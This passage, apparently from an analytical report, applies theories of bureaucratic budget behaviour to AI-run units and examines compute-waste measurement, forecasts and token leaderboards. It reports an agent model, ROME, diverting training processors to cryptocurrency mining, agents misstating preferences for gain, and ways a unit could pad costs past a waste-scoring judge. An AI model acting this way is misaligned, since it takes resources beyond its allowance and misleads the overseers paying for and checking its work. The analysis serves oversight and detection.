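On average, staff gave about 32 of the 41 answers Walker expected from Dunleavy's type and about 23 of those he expected from Niskanen's. By his test, 36 of the 43 respondents fit Dunleavy's type, 13 fit Meyer's and 2 fit Niskanen's, with some fitting more than one. Walker concluded that the evidence favored Dunleavy.

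There are three reasons to doubt this. Walker's Niskanen type values perquisites and discretionary money, so it already includes the slack that Migué and Bélanger added, and the game couldn't have separated budget-maximizing from slack-seeking officials. Only three of the respondents were senior managers, the group whose behavior Dunleavy mainly wanted to explain. Walker also counted a wish to broaden the agency's responsibilities as consistent with Dunleavy, although a budget-maximizing official should want that too.

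The statistics are also questionable. Walker hypothesized that a true type would always give all 41 expected answers, which leaves no room for chance. But his formula allows a standard deviation of √41, or about 6.4 answers, and accepts anyone within roughly two standard deviations, so 29 matching answers were enough to pass.

In the budget allocations, however, most respondents favored their own division, as Niskanen's model predicts. Walker's table of individual choices shows that, with the total budget at its current level, 29 of the 43 gave their own division more, 9 left it alone and 5 cut it, although he reported that many moved money away from theirs. Seven of the nine people in Finance raised Finance's budget, while only two of the other 34 did.

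Walker also thought that staff shared a preference for Planning and Marketing, especially in the two rounds where the total changed. The printed percentages for those rounds can't be right. Every respondent appears to cut Transit Operations, by far the largest division, by more than half and at least quadruple Marketing's budget, whether the total went up or down. The columns seem to be mislabeled, so only the first round is usable.

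In that round, people whose answers fit Dunleavy's model of officials moved money more as Niskanen's model predicts. That doesn't prove they were selfish, because staff may know more about what their own division needs, and no real money changed hands. But it's a good reason not to rely on what officials say they prefer. Marsh and colleagues' interviews with senior civil servants have the same weakness, since an official who says she enjoys management may still delegate it when she can. Interviews are better for finding out which categories are wrong. An AI-run unit's answers about its preferences could likewise help an analyst define the kinds of work, but a record of what it did with its budget would be better evidence of which kind it prefers.

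### Budgets that sort units by their choices

*Screening budgets* (Wagner, Miller and Zeckhauser, 2006) is the closest precedent for inferring a unit's type from its choices. In the paper, a sponsor funds several units and can't tell which are productive. Asking them doesn't help, because every unit wants as much money as it can get. But the sponsor can offer different combinations of spending and watch which one each unit takes.

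In their model, a unit spends P on personnel and M on materials. Productive and unproductive units get the same benefit from personnel, but productive ones do more with materials. In the paper's numerical example, their outputs are

productive: 8.7 · P^0.2 · M^0.4

unproductive: 8.7 · P^0.2 · M^0.1

and 30% of units are productive. The sponsor wants to maximize total output minus what she spends.

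If she knew which units were productive, she would give a productive unit 24 and an unproductive one 3. If she offered those two budgets without knowing, every unit would claim to be productive and take the 24.

Suppose instead that the sponsor starts by giving every unit the same budget, split evenly between personnel and materials. A productive unit would gladly trade a dollar of personnel for a dollar of materials, but an unproductive one would lose by it. The sponsor can therefore create a second budget with more materials, less personnel and a little extra money without tempting the unproductive units to switch. She can keep shifting the mix and adding money as long as the unproductive units still prefer their own budget.

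She offers one budget with 7.3 for materials and 1.7 for personnel, and another with 1.7 for materials and 3.5 for personnel. An unproductive unit would produce the same amount with either, so it has no reason to pretend to be productive. A productive unit strongly prefers the first because the gain in materials is much larger than the loss in personnel.

| Budget rule | Productive unit (materials / personnel) | Unproductive unit (materials / personnel) | Sponsor's net gain |
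|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor knows each unit's type | 16.0 / 8.0 | 1.0 / 2.0 | 9.70 |
| Screening budgets | 7.3 / 1.7 | 1.7 / 3.5 | 8.34 |
| Same total for all, free to reallocate | 3.7 / 1.8 | 1.8 / 3.7 | 7.85 |
| Same fixed amounts for all | 2.7 / 2.6 | 2.7 / 2.6 | 7.55 |

Screening recovers about 37% of the sponsor's loss from not knowing the units' types under fixed budgets. It can't recover all of it because a unit's choice is informative only if it involves some loss. The productive unit gets less money than it should and has to spend too much of it on materials, while the unproductive one gets more than it should.

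The method fails if the two types want the same mix of resources. For example, if the productive unit worked better with materials and personnel in equal proportion, both types would make the same trades under any pair of budgets.

Wagner and colleagues then looked for this pattern in the accounts of a large European electricity company. They had 25 yearly observations from its five regional service centers, covering 1998 to 2003. Managers could shift money between personnel and materials during the year. Materials spending varied much more than personnel spending, so the model predicts that the company would be more generous to centers that overspent on materials.

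When a center spent 10% more on materials than planned, its total spending exceeded the plan by 5.9% more. Overspending on personnel had no such effect. But materials made up nearly half of planned spending, so a 10% overrun on materials would by itself raise the total by almost 5%, which accounts for most of the 5.9%.

The next year's budgets are better evidence, because a past overrun doesn't automatically raise them. A center that had overspent on materials by an extra 10% got operating budget growth about 2.3 percentage points higher. But that regression explains only about 16% of the variation and uses data from just five centers. Managers also told the researchers that the productivity of materials depended heavily on the landscape where the company was building its lines. A simpler explanation may therefore be that headquarters accepted that some regions needed more materials, without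 sorting anyone by productivity. The researchers couldn't test this because they had data only on each center's budgets and spending, not on what it produced.

They also tested whether when a unit spends reveals its type. Centers that overspent early in the year got larger budgets the following year, which fits a version of the model in which productive units spend early. The method worked less well within the year, since centers that overspent in the first half tended to overspend in the second half too. One explanation they offer is a soft budget constraint, meaning that the sponsor covers overruns whatever she said beforehand. Jenkins's budget constraint was very soft because the account refilled itself.

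The types in this model differ in productivity, and all of them want bigger budgets. To separate units with different goals, a sponsor would need offers that those goals rank differently. In the worked example, she could let the unit choose among four:

- 80 tasks for $4,800
- 40 tasks for $3,200
- the 10 design tasks for $600, with the 30 routine tasks going to another unit
- all 40 tasks for $2,400

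The budget-maximizing unit should take the first option, which has the largest budget. The slack-seeking unit should take the second, which leaves it $800 of slack. The reshaping unit should take the third. An honest unit should prefer the fourth, because it gives the sponsor the same work as the third without the cost of handing tasks over. A careless unit might choose differently each time, so the sponsor would have to repeat the offer.

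This extends the method well beyond what Wagner and colleagues tested. Their model assumes that the sponsor commits to the menu in advance and honors the choice, but a unit that expects her to cut its budget after it picks the $4,800 offer has a reason to pick the $2,400 one. A unit might also choose $2,400 because the instructions make thrift sound like the right answer, whatever it would do with a real budget. Changing the wording and order of the offers would catch some of this, but the sponsor should still compare the unit's choice with how it spends money when it hasn't been asked to choose.

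In *Solomonic separation*, Miller, Wagner and Zeckhauser (2013) proposed a different menu, in which units choose between a certain budget and a gamble between two budgets. This separates productive from unproductive units if the productive ones are also more willing to take risks, as was true of the people they surveyed. There is no obvious reason for this to hold for AI agents, whose willingness to gamble may depend on their instructions. A sponsor would have to establish the link on units of known productivity before using the method on others.

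### What logs and repeated runs add

Most of these studies needed a figure for minimum cost but lacked one. Efficiency scores could at best compare an agency with its most efficient peer. Wagner and colleagues had detailed spending data but no measure of output, and the Swedish evidence was limited to the number of staff.

Logs solve the simplest part of this problem, because they show the sponsor of an AI-run unit how much compute the unit used for each task, rather than a yearly total.

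To estimate the minimum cost of the summer's tests, the manager of the testing group could have a fresh set of agents redo them using cheaper models and no duplicate work. If the new runs cost $55,000 on average and the results are as good, the group's $80,000 bill included at least $25,000 of slack. The average is only an upper limit on the minimum cost, since there may be a cheaper method that nobody has tried. But unlike the Illinois scores, it doesn't depend on finding an efficient peer.

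Dahlberg needed a quirk in the Swedish grant rules to find similar municipalities with different amounts of money. The manager can make that comparison herself by rerunning the testing group with different budgets.

Neither logs nor reruns measure quality. The $55,000 runs may have been cheaper because they skipped checks that would have caught a serious bug, in which case the group's extra spending was useful. Automated checks can confirm that the tests run, but someone who knows the product has to judge whether they test the right things.

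## Observed compute use in agent traces, company records and one training incident

Even without rerunning anything or changing budgets, a sponsor can use her agents' spending records to estimate roughly how much of the bill was avoidable. The records are much less useful for explaining why the unit spent the money.

### Eight models on the same 500 tasks

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* covers eight language models that each attempted 500 coding tasks four times in the same harness, for a total of 16,000 runs. The tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues with tests that check each fix. None of the agents had a budget to defend or a sponsor to bargain with, so the spread in their spending shows how much bills can vary without budget-maximizing, slack-seeking or remit-reshaping motives.

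On average, the most expensive of a model's four runs at a task cost about twice as much as the cheapest, which implies a standard deviation of roughly a third of the mean. If runs vary independently, the total cost of 1,000 tasks would have a standard deviation of about 1% of its mean. Chance could therefore easily double the cost of a single test but is very unlikely to double the testing group's quarterly bill. This calculation ignores the rare runs that cost many times the usual amount, and it fails if something affects every run at once, such as a change of model.

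On the same tasks, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5. The same models were the heavy users on the 230 tasks that all eight models solved and on the 100 that all eight failed, so they weren't simply attempting harder problems. They opened and edited files more often, and for several of them about half of these actions repeated an earlier one on the same file. Newer models have since replaced all eight, so the rankings are out of date. But if the testing group had switched from GPT-5 to Kimi-K2 in July, its token count would probably have risen on every kind of test, whatever its agents were aiming for.

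A higher token count still wouldn't prove that the group was paying more than it needed to. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats tokens as an input to production that can partly replace a stronger model, because a small model may reach the same answer by reasoning for longer. Suppose the small model uses 5 million tokens at $1 per million, while a large model uses 1 million at $10 per million. The small model uses five times as many tokens but costs half as much. A sponsor estimating slack should therefore work in dollars, or in processor hours if she owns the hardware.

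Tasks that cost more had lower success rates, but that could be because they were harder. A fairer comparison ranks one model's four runs at the same task by cost. Success rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then leveled off, while repeated viewing and editing of the same files rose sharply. On average, the extra spending on the most expensive runs brought no improvement that the tests could detect. A spending cap could still have done harm, because an agent that makes an early mistake may need a long run to recover from it. Capping that run could leave the sponsor with a smaller bill but a failed task.

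The models also used more tokens on the tasks that none of them could solve than on those that all of them solved. The difference was under 0.5 million tokens for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 and about 2 million for Kimi-K2. One likely explanation is that the models can't reliably recognize a hopeless task and stop. A unit that deliberately padded its compute use could do so on tasks it solves, where the sponsor gets what she ordered and is less likely to ask questions. So if most of a unit's excess use is on tasks it fails, carelessness is the more likely explanation. Excess use on tasks it solves is less informative, because the wasteful models repeated themselves there too.

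None of these comparisons shows the minimum compute a task needs, because even the run that used the least of the four may have wasted some. The agents' own forecasts don't show it either, since they tend to be too low.

### Estimating waste by deleting it

Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, looked for waste inside each run. They routed every call between the harness and the model through a separate program that recorded the text and token counts. The agents didn't control that program, so its records count as metered use.

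Another language model, acting as a judge, then read each complete run and marked text that the agent could have left out. It looked for repetition of information already in the conversation, repeated requests for data that hadn't changed, and filler such as long preambles. Zeng and colleagues call these *strict waste*. The judge separately marked *detours*, which are explorations that seemed reasonable at the time but turned out to be unnecessary.

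The researchers checked the judge by deleting the strict waste from the history of an unfinished run and letting the agent continue. They used Kimi-K3 because its reasoning is fully visible. On SWE-bench Verified, they made the deletion a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through, removing between 14% and 20% of what the model had written. At all three points, the success rate was the same with and without the deletion.

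The results were more mixed on MCP-Atlas, which gives agents open-ended tasks and many unfamiliar tools. Deletion after the second or third turn did no harm, but deletion after the first turn lowered success from 75.3% to 65.6%. Nine tasks went from solved to unsolved, and none went from unsolved to solved. The judge had marked nearly half of the agent's text by the end of the first turn, and some of that text was evidently useful. Restating the instructions before starting may help an agent complete the task.

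Zeng and colleagues also compared the agent's next action with and without the marked text, sampling 16 continuations of each. The action changed significantly in 3.0% of turns on SWE-bench Verified, below the 5% expected by chance at their threshold, and in 10.5% on MCP-Atlas, about twice the chance level. When they deleted all the earlier reasoning instead, the figures were 25.0% and 37.9%.

Finally, they pruned the reasoning while the agent was working. At each turn, the judge removed repetition and filler, and the model then chose its action based on what was left.

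| Treatment of the reasoning | SWE-bench Verified: removed | SWE-bench Verified: tasks solved | MCP-Atlas: removed | MCP-Atlas: tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 0% | 89.0% | 0% | 65.0% |
| Repetition and filler removed | 41% | 89.5% | 46% | 62.3% |
| All removed | 100% | 73.0% | 100% | 56.0% |

The agents could evidently do almost as well without a large part of their reasoning. Removing it doesn't yet make them cheaper to run, because the model has to write the text before the judge can remove it, and the judge costs money too.

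Across all the runs, which included recent models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, the judge marked about 18% of output tokens as waste. The pruning figures are higher partly because they cover only Kimi-K3's reasoning. The other models' providers hide or summarize the reasoning, so the judge relied mostly on replies and tool calls, and the estimate leaves out any waste in the hidden part.

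This comes close to measuring slack. In the worked example, four different kinds of unit fit the $3,200 invoice for 40 tasks. If a judge marks $800 worth of text and the results hold up after it is deleted, the minimum cost is at most $2,400, or $60 per task. That rules out the honest and budget-maximizing units, which fit the invoice only if each task really costs $80, and leaves the slack-seeking and careless ones. If an agent fetches the same file three times, the deletion test can show that once was enough, but not whether the agent was padding its bill or had lost track of what it had read.

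*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* found that input tokens account for most of the cost of agentic coding, even with providers' discount on text they have already processed. The harness resends the whole conversation to the model in every round. An agent that wastes 18% of its output tokens is therefore not wasting 18% of its bill. Padding written early also costs more than its output price, because the model rereads it in every later round.

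Detours were the largest category of waste for almost every model, and they make the estimate harder to interpret. In hindsight, a unit fixing a bug could have opened the right file immediately, but a sponsor can't reasonably blame it for opening three wrong ones first. If she counts only strict waste as slack, the figure falls well below 18% of output.

In other ways, the deletion method probably underestimates waste. For more than 45% of tasks, one agent's waste exceeded the entire output of another agent that solved the task. Trimming a compute-heavy run can't turn it into a better approach, so the successful agent that used the least compute will often be a better guide to the minimum needed. The method also takes the list of tasks as given, so it can't detect overproduction any better than the Illinois efficiency scores could.

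### Spending that the waste score misses

Most models have a reasoning-effort setting that controls how much they reason before they act. Zeng and colleagues ran Kimi-K3 on the same tasks at four levels. Going from Low to High used 0.99 million more tokens and raised the success rate from 69.7% to 78.4%. Going from High to Max used another 0.80 million with no measurable gain. Of those extra tokens, 81% went to tasks whose outcome didn't change and only 12% to failures that Max fixed.

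On tasks that the model solved at both settings, Max cost 1.62 times as much as High, but the share marked as waste rose only from 23.7% to 24.9%. If such a task cost $100 at High, it would cost $162 at Max, and the judge would mark about $40 of that as waste. The sponsor could have saved $62 by choosing High, and more by also cutting the waste in the High run.

As effort rose on the coding tasks, the reasoning shifted most toward checking results. Much of the additional work was therefore not repetition or filler. A sponsor may value checks that don't raise the benchmark score, so she would need to look at the quality of the work before treating the whole $62 as slack.

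The waste score had a more serious flaw, which showed up when the researchers switched off the agents' internet access in an experiment. The agents often kept trying to install software or looked for other ways to reach resources they had lost. They produced substantially more output, but the measured share of waste fell because the judge considered each retry reasonable on its own. A sponsor who followed only that score would have thought her agents were becoming more efficient.

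A slack-seeking unit could exploit the same weakness. Without repeating itself or writing filler, it could spend the surplus on plausible second opinions and alternative approaches, and a judge that assessed these one by one would approve most of them. The sponsor should therefore track the cost of each finished task alongside the waste score. If the cost rises while the score improves, either the tasks have become harder or the unit is spending money in ways the judge can't detect.

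### Apparent slack from the harness

A unit can also look wasteful because of software it didn't choose. Zeng and colleagues ran Kimi-K3 at the same effort in five harnesses on SWE-bench Verified and MCP-Atlas. The model produced more than four times as much reasoning in one harness as in another on the same tasks.

Some of the waste came from mistakes in the harness. Three of the five harnesses started coding tasks in the wrong Python environment. In many runs, the agent's code failed to import what it needed and the agent tried again. One of the three also offered the model a timeout setting that the harness's own software rejected, so the model had to repeat the call. A suspicious sponsor might mistake these retries for padding by the agent, but the harness caused them, and the sponsor would often have chosen the harness.

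Broad features of a harness did not predict waste well. OpenClaw, for example, offered many more tools than the other harnesses but had only moderate waste. Some habits also appeared in every harness. On the coding tasks, Kimi-K3 often wrote out from memory what it believed was the project's original fix, then abandoned it. It did this at nearly the same rate across harnesses but almost never on MCP-Atlas, so the cause is probably the combination of model and task.

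If the testing group's waste disappears when the manager moves the same model and tasks to another harness, she should repair the old harness before accusing anyone of seeking slack. If the waste persists, the harness is a less likely cause, although the agents may still be careless. The result is harder to interpret when agents can modify their own harness, because they are partly responsible for a faulty setup they could easily have fixed.

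In the OpenHands harness, about 10% of the MCP-Atlas runs accounted for 73% of all turns. A sponsor who saw only the quarterly total might conclude that the unit had inflated every run, when a few had gone on far too long. This concentration looks more like carelessness than a policy of padding, which would probably spread the excess more evenly to avoid attracting attention.

### Token leaderboards at Meta and Amazon

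In 2026, staff at several technology companies began competing to use the most tokens, a practice known as tokenmaxxing. These cases show that compute bills can rise when people gain status from heavy use, but they are not evidence about how AI-run units behave, because people controlled the agents.

A Meta employee built a leaderboard called Claudeonomics, after Anthropic's Claude models. Munis (2026) reports in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* that it listed the top 250 token users among more than 85,000 employees and awarded titles such as "Token Legend". Total use on the dashboard exceeded 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and some employees had agents work for hours to raise their counts. Munis calculates that, at $5 per million tokens, the top user's 281 billion tokens could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million. The real figure may be much lower if most of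 the tokens were cached text billed at a discount. The employee took the leaderboard down two days after news of it broke.

Amazon's version was an unofficial ranking called Kirorank, which scored employees on their activity on the company's coding platform. Some of them reportedly ran agents on pointless tasks to climb it. Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, reports that Amazon had told staff their token use wouldn't count in performance reviews, but several feared that managers were watching anyway. The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks* reports that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, told staff the ranking had created extra costs. Amazon closed it on May 29 and told Fortune (2026) that it had been a beta used by only some employees.

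A sponsor would classify this behavior differently depending on what she counts as output. Suppose a unit does the usual 40 tasks and then 10 pointless ones, all at $60 each, for a total of $3,000. If she counts every task, she sees 50 done at minimum cost, which looks like overproduction. If she counts only the tasks she wanted, she sees 40 done at $75 each, which looks like slack.

Neither the budget-maximizing nor the slack-seeking label quite fits. Niskanen's officials also cared about reputation, but their bureau produced something its sponsor valued, whereas nobody at Amazon wanted the pointless jobs. The money does count as slack, but the employees had no surplus left to enjoy, because they had used up the tokens and had only their rank to show for it. Calling the rank a perk bought with slack would stretch Migué and Bélanger's model to cover almost any waste that someone likes. The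 remit-reshaping model fits no better, since the pointless jobs were nobody's preferred kind of work and there is no sign that staff dropped other tasks to do them.

An AI-run unit could behave the same way without caring about status if its scoring rule rewarded token use. The sponsor might not consider that rule a mistake. Munis reports that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer on $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens. A unit that received that message as an instruction would run up a large bill by following it.

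The best sign of this pattern would be metered use that rises when the scoring starts and falls when it stops, while useful output stays about the same. Amazon could check this by comparing the weeks before and after May 29, though it doesn't appear to have published the figures. A budget-maximizing or slack-seeking unit would have no reason to change its behavior on that date unless its budget also depended on the ranking.

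Amazon still measures compute use. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, an October memo to engineers, Terkowitz (2026) calls token counts and similar metrics "deeply flawed" and warns that they could raise costs if managers turn them into targets. The memo also reports that they correlate well with the outputs that matter. Productive teams may well use more tokens, which would explain the correlation, but it should weaken once staff find out that tokens alone earn credit.

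According to *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026), the memo advises managers to compare the lightest and heaviest users on their teams and ask whether the heaviest users' output has risen to match. A sponsor could do the same with an AI-run unit's subagents or its most expensive tasks. She would need a measure of output that the unit can't inflate as easily as its compute use, because if she counted code changes, for example, the unit might simply make more of them.

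Constantin (2026) writes in *Tokenminimizing* that by June AT&T was also limiting some employees' access to an AI coding tool, and Meta was reportedly cutting back staff spending on AI. Like Uber's limit, these measures restrain spending regardless of its cause.

### Processors diverted to cryptocurrency mining

In at least one case, an agent misdirected computing power without being asked to. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report from a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, describes training an agent model called ROME with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns high scores. During this process, ROME diverted some of the processors meant for its training to mining cryptocurrency, a kind of computation that earns digital money, though mining was neither requested in its tasks nor needed to complete them.

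The team learned of the activity when Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. They at first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder, but the alerts kept returning at irregular intervals over several runs. The alerts coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and executing code, and the model's logs showed that it had started the activity itself.

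A sponsor who metered only tokens might have missed the mining, because it uses processor hours and a program can run for a long time without the model writing any more text. A judge that looked for wasted text would have found very little. If a unit can run its own programs, metering therefore has to cover processors and network traffic as well as tokens.

ROME wasn't an AI-run unit, because it was a model in training that had no sponsor to bargain with and sent no invoices. The incident can still be compared with the predictions of the budget-maximizing, slack-seeking and remit-reshaping models.

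The budget-maximizing model fits worst. Mining gave the team no output that could justify a larger budget, and nothing in the team's account suggests that the agent asked for one. If the agent had used the proceeds to buy more computing power, its aim would have been closer to that of Niskanen's bureaucrat, but in his model the extra resources come from a sponsor, and here they would not have.

Slack-seeking looks like a closer fit, because the agent used processors the team was paying for on something other than the assigned work. *Let It Flow* describes the mining as diverting compute from training and raising costs. But to apply the label, we would need to know whether the agent still completed its tasks in those episodes and who could have spent the proceeds. The team's account doesn't settle either point, and it gives no figures for the hours diverted or the money earned.

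The reshaping model requires the analyst to name a preference in advance, and nobody had predicted one for mining. The case for reshaping would be stronger if the agent repeatedly abandoned different kinds of tasks to mine.

The remaining explanation is an accident of training, which would make ROME closest to the careless unit. The team calls the events "instrumental side effects" of autonomous tool use. "Instrumental" suggests that the agent acquired resources to serve some further goal, but "side effect" suggests that the mining served none. Training can also strengthen a useless action if it occurs in episodes that score well for other reasons.

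The training logs might distinguish some of these possibilities. If mining became more common during training, and episodes with mining scored higher than similar episodes without it, then training was probably reinforcing it. If mining stayed rare and made no difference to the score, it was more likely a chance result of exploration. It would also help to know whether the agent took only idle processors, as a slack-seeking unit might, or slowed its own assigned work.

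The team went through its logs, but its purpose was to sort unsafe behavior into broad categories such as security and controllability. According to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*, it then tightened the restrictions on the model and changed the training to prevent a recurrence. That was sensible, but it means any answer would now have to come from the old logs.

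## Cost forecasts and usage reports checked against meters

The team that trained ROME learned of the mining from a firewall that the agent did not control. A sponsor with a similar independent record can compare it with what her unit tells her about its costs. The three models predict different gaps between the two.

### Four figures for one job

A unit requests an amount before it starts and reports an amount when it finishes. The other two figures are its metered use and its minimum cost. If the sponsor grants the request in full, slack is the sum of three gaps:

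slack = (requested − reported) + (reported − metered) + (metered − minimum)

When a unit requests more money than it reports using, it admits that it didn't need the difference. If it reports more use than the meter recorded, the report is false. Any metered use above the minimum needed is compute that the unit used but could have done without.

The table uses the earlier order for 40 tasks, each with a true cost of $60, and a meter that counts only work on the assigned tasks. The honest and careless units start with forecasts that are too low, as real agents usually do.

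| Unit | Requested | Reported | Metered | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack-seeking, pads the report | $3,200 | $3,200 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Slack-seeking, pads the work | $3,200 | $3,200 | $3,200 | $2,400 |
| Budget-maximizing, 80 tasks | $4,800 | $4,800 | $4,800 | $4,800 |
| Reshaping | $2,400 | $2,400 | $600, plus $1,800 in the other unit | $2,400 |
| Honest | $1,800 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
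| Careless | $1,800 | $3,200 | $3,200 | $2,400 |

The slack-seeking unit always has an $800 gap in its favor somewhere. If it pads the work, the sponsor can find the gap only by estimating the minimum, for example with cheaper reruns or the deletion test that Zeng and colleagues used. A careless unit has the same metered use and minimum as the padding unit. Only their requests differ, because the padding unit plans to use $3,200 and asks for it, while the careless unit doesn't foresee the overrun.

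The budget-maximizing unit can report every figure truthfully. If it lies, it exaggerates what a smaller order would cost, as Friedman described, and the sponsor can check that quote against a meter only by placing the smaller order.

One large request proves little, because an honest unit may be cautious or guess badly. But if an honest unit asked for $3,200 and used $2,400, it should ask for less next quarter. A slack-seeking unit would be expected to keep asking for more than it uses, even after it has learned what the tasks cost.

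### Agents that forecast their own costs

A sponsor who uses requests as evidence needs to know how well agents forecast when they have no reason to pad their estimates. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, researchers asked each of eight models to predict its own token use on the same coding tasks. Each agent could inspect the code and run existing tests, but it had to return an estimate for each stage of the work instead of a fix. The prompt included one worked example.

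The highest correlation between predicted and actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, which accounts for only about 15% of the variation in use. All eight models tended to guess too low, especially for input tokens, where predictions stayed low even when actual use ran into the millions. Removing the worked example, which ended with an estimate of about 1.27 million tokens, made the underestimates worse and lowered the correlations to between 0.12 and 0.21, so staying close to the example's estimate does not seem to explain the low guesses. The researchers could check this only for Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, because most of the other models stopped following the instructions reliably without it.

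Forecasts also cost money. With GPT-5.2, predicting a task's cost was less than 6% as expensive as doing the task. With Sonnet 4.5 it was about a third as expensive, and with Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 it was more than twice as expensive as the task itself. A sponsor who required an estimate from either Sonnet 3.7 or Sonnet 4 before every $60 task would more than triple her bill.

An agent should be able to forecast its total usage better once it is halfway through a task, so Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, collected forecasts throughout. They let an agent finish a task without a budget limit and logged the run. They then showed the same model the log up to each turn, with the amount used so far, and asked it to give lower and upper bounds on what the rest would take or declare the task impossible. Because the questions came after the run, the tokens used for forecasting didn't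 distort the measured usage for the task.

They tested five models in four settings: the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, multi-step information searches, coding tasks from SWE-bench, and a simulated warehouse where the agent managed money, time and storage space. In all 20 combinations of model and setting, the forecast ranges that missed were more often too low than too high. On the coding tasks, the true figure fell inside the range 44.3% of the time for GPT-5.2 Instant and 6.5% for Qwen3-235B. The highest rate in any setting was 50.2%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro in the warehouse.

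Models that were good at the work weren't necessarily good at predicting its cost. On the search tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest success rate, but its forecast ranges contained the true figure less often than Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Across all combinations, the correlation between success and forecast quality was only about 0.35. So a sponsor can't assume that a capable unit with poor forecasts is hiding something.

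The agents also recognized failure late. In runs that eventually failed, they still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their warnings were still useful. Stopping each run as soon as the agent rated the task impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, but it would have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

Training improved forecasts, but unevenly. Lin and colleagues trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B to forecast its own usage on Sokoban. Worked examples alone raised its accuracy at judging feasibility from 25.5% to about 90%. With examples and reinforcement learning, the share of its ranges that contained the true figure rose from 10.5% to 47%. The same method reached 78.5% for costs in the warehouse and 0% on SWE-bench. On tasks they hadn't trained on, models kept only 17% to 36% of their score.

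The training also showed that a scoring rule can easily distort forecasts. When the training examples used very wide ranges, more than 90% of the model's ranges contained the true figure, but their midpoints were typically off by 170%. Reinforcement learning without examples produced models that labeled everything impossible or exploited the scoring rule with invalid answers. Similarly, a sponsor who penalizes only overruns will probably get high estimates, even from a unit that has no use for the surplus.

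### What the low forecasts rule out

A unit that pads its requests has to forecast more than it will use. If agents did this out of habit, perhaps because they had learned it from human budgets, these experiments should have shown it. Instead, every model forecast less than it used, which is fairly good evidence against a general habit of padding.

But both studies compared forecasts with actual use rather than with the minimum the task required. Suppose an agent predicts $55 for a task, uses $75 and could have managed with $60. Its forecast was closer to the minimum than its actual spending was. Agents may well forecast a run without detours. This would also help explain why they underestimate input tokens most, since each detour lengthens the conversation that the harness keeps resending.

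A forecast can be padded and still be too low. A model whose honest guess for a $60 task is $40 could add $10 and still underestimate the cost. The sponsor should therefore compare her unit's requests with what the same model predicts when nothing depends on the answer. If the unit asks for $50 when its model normally guesses $40, she should investigate, even though the task ends up costing $60.

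Outside the laboratory, a low request may be a tactic, as when contractors bid low to win a job and make up the difference later. If the sponsor covers overruns, a unit could ask for $1,800, start work, and request another $1,400 when stopping would waste what she has already paid. It would end up with the same $3,200 as the unit that asked for everything at the start. This tactic can't explain the experimental results, because nobody approved or refused requests in the experiments, but it could easily happen under the kind of soft budget constraint that Wagner and colleagues described.

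### When the forecast sets the budget

The agents in these studies gained nothing from a high forecast. A real unit's budget may depend on its forecast, and there is reason to think this would change what agents report.

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) studied rules that assign places to participants based on their stated preferences. Some of these rules let a participant get a better place by misstating its preferences. Language-model agents misreported thoroughly under those rules, and rules that removed the advantage worked better on them than on people.

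*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested a situation closer to a budget negotiation. Two agents divided 100 game tokens in proportion to how much each said the tokens were worth to it. If both true values were 50, honest agents would get 50 tokens each, but an agent that claimed 150 against an honest one would get 75. The researchers varied the penalty for misstatement, and this mattered more than the instructions or the gap between the true values. With a penalty of 250, more than an agent could win, five of the six models almost stopped misstating. The sixth, Llama 3.3 70B, barely changed.

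In several of the other tasks, Zaman and colleagues found that describing an incentive in the prompt had much less effect. A sponsor who says she values accurate reports may therefore achieve little unless she also attaches consequences to their accuracy. The bargaining result is only a rough guide to cost reports, because the bargaining agents knew their valuations exactly, while agents asked about their costs are mostly guessing.

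No published experiment appears to let an agent's cost report determine how much a sponsor grants it. The nearest case is *SelfBudgeter* (2025), which trains a model to predict how many tokens a problem needs and then keep to that figure. The prediction becomes a limit, but no sponsor decides whether to believe it. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026), a randomized experiment on coding agents, the researchers set the caps themselves.

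Accounting researchers have run experiments on budget padding by people for about three decades. Managers who know their own costs report them and can gain by overstating them, but they often pad less than economic theory predicts. A sponsor could run a similar test on AI agents by having the same model forecast costs for the same tasks under two rules. Under the first, the forecast has no consequences, while under the second it sets the unit's allowance, and the unit may spend any surplus as it likes. A slack-seeking unit should forecast higher costs under the second rule.

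An honest unit might also ask for somewhat more than it expects to spend, because a forecast that becomes a cap needs a safety margin. In the repeated coding runs, the cost of a task had a standard deviation of roughly a third of its average. For 40 independent tasks averaging $60, the expected total is $2,400, with a standard deviation of about $126. A margin of two standard deviations would bring the request to about $2,650, whereas $3,200 is more than six standard deviations above the expected total. A new unit that doesn't yet know its average cost could reasonably ask for a larger margin, but this justification should weaken with each quarter of recorded costs.

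### Can the sponsor trust the token count?

So far we have assumed that the meter is correct. When a unit rents its models, however, the meter reading is often a token count from the company that sells the tokens. The unit doesn't control that count, but the seller has a financial interest in it. If a provider bills $3,200 for $2,400 worth of tokens, an honest unit looks like a slack-seeking one that pads its work.

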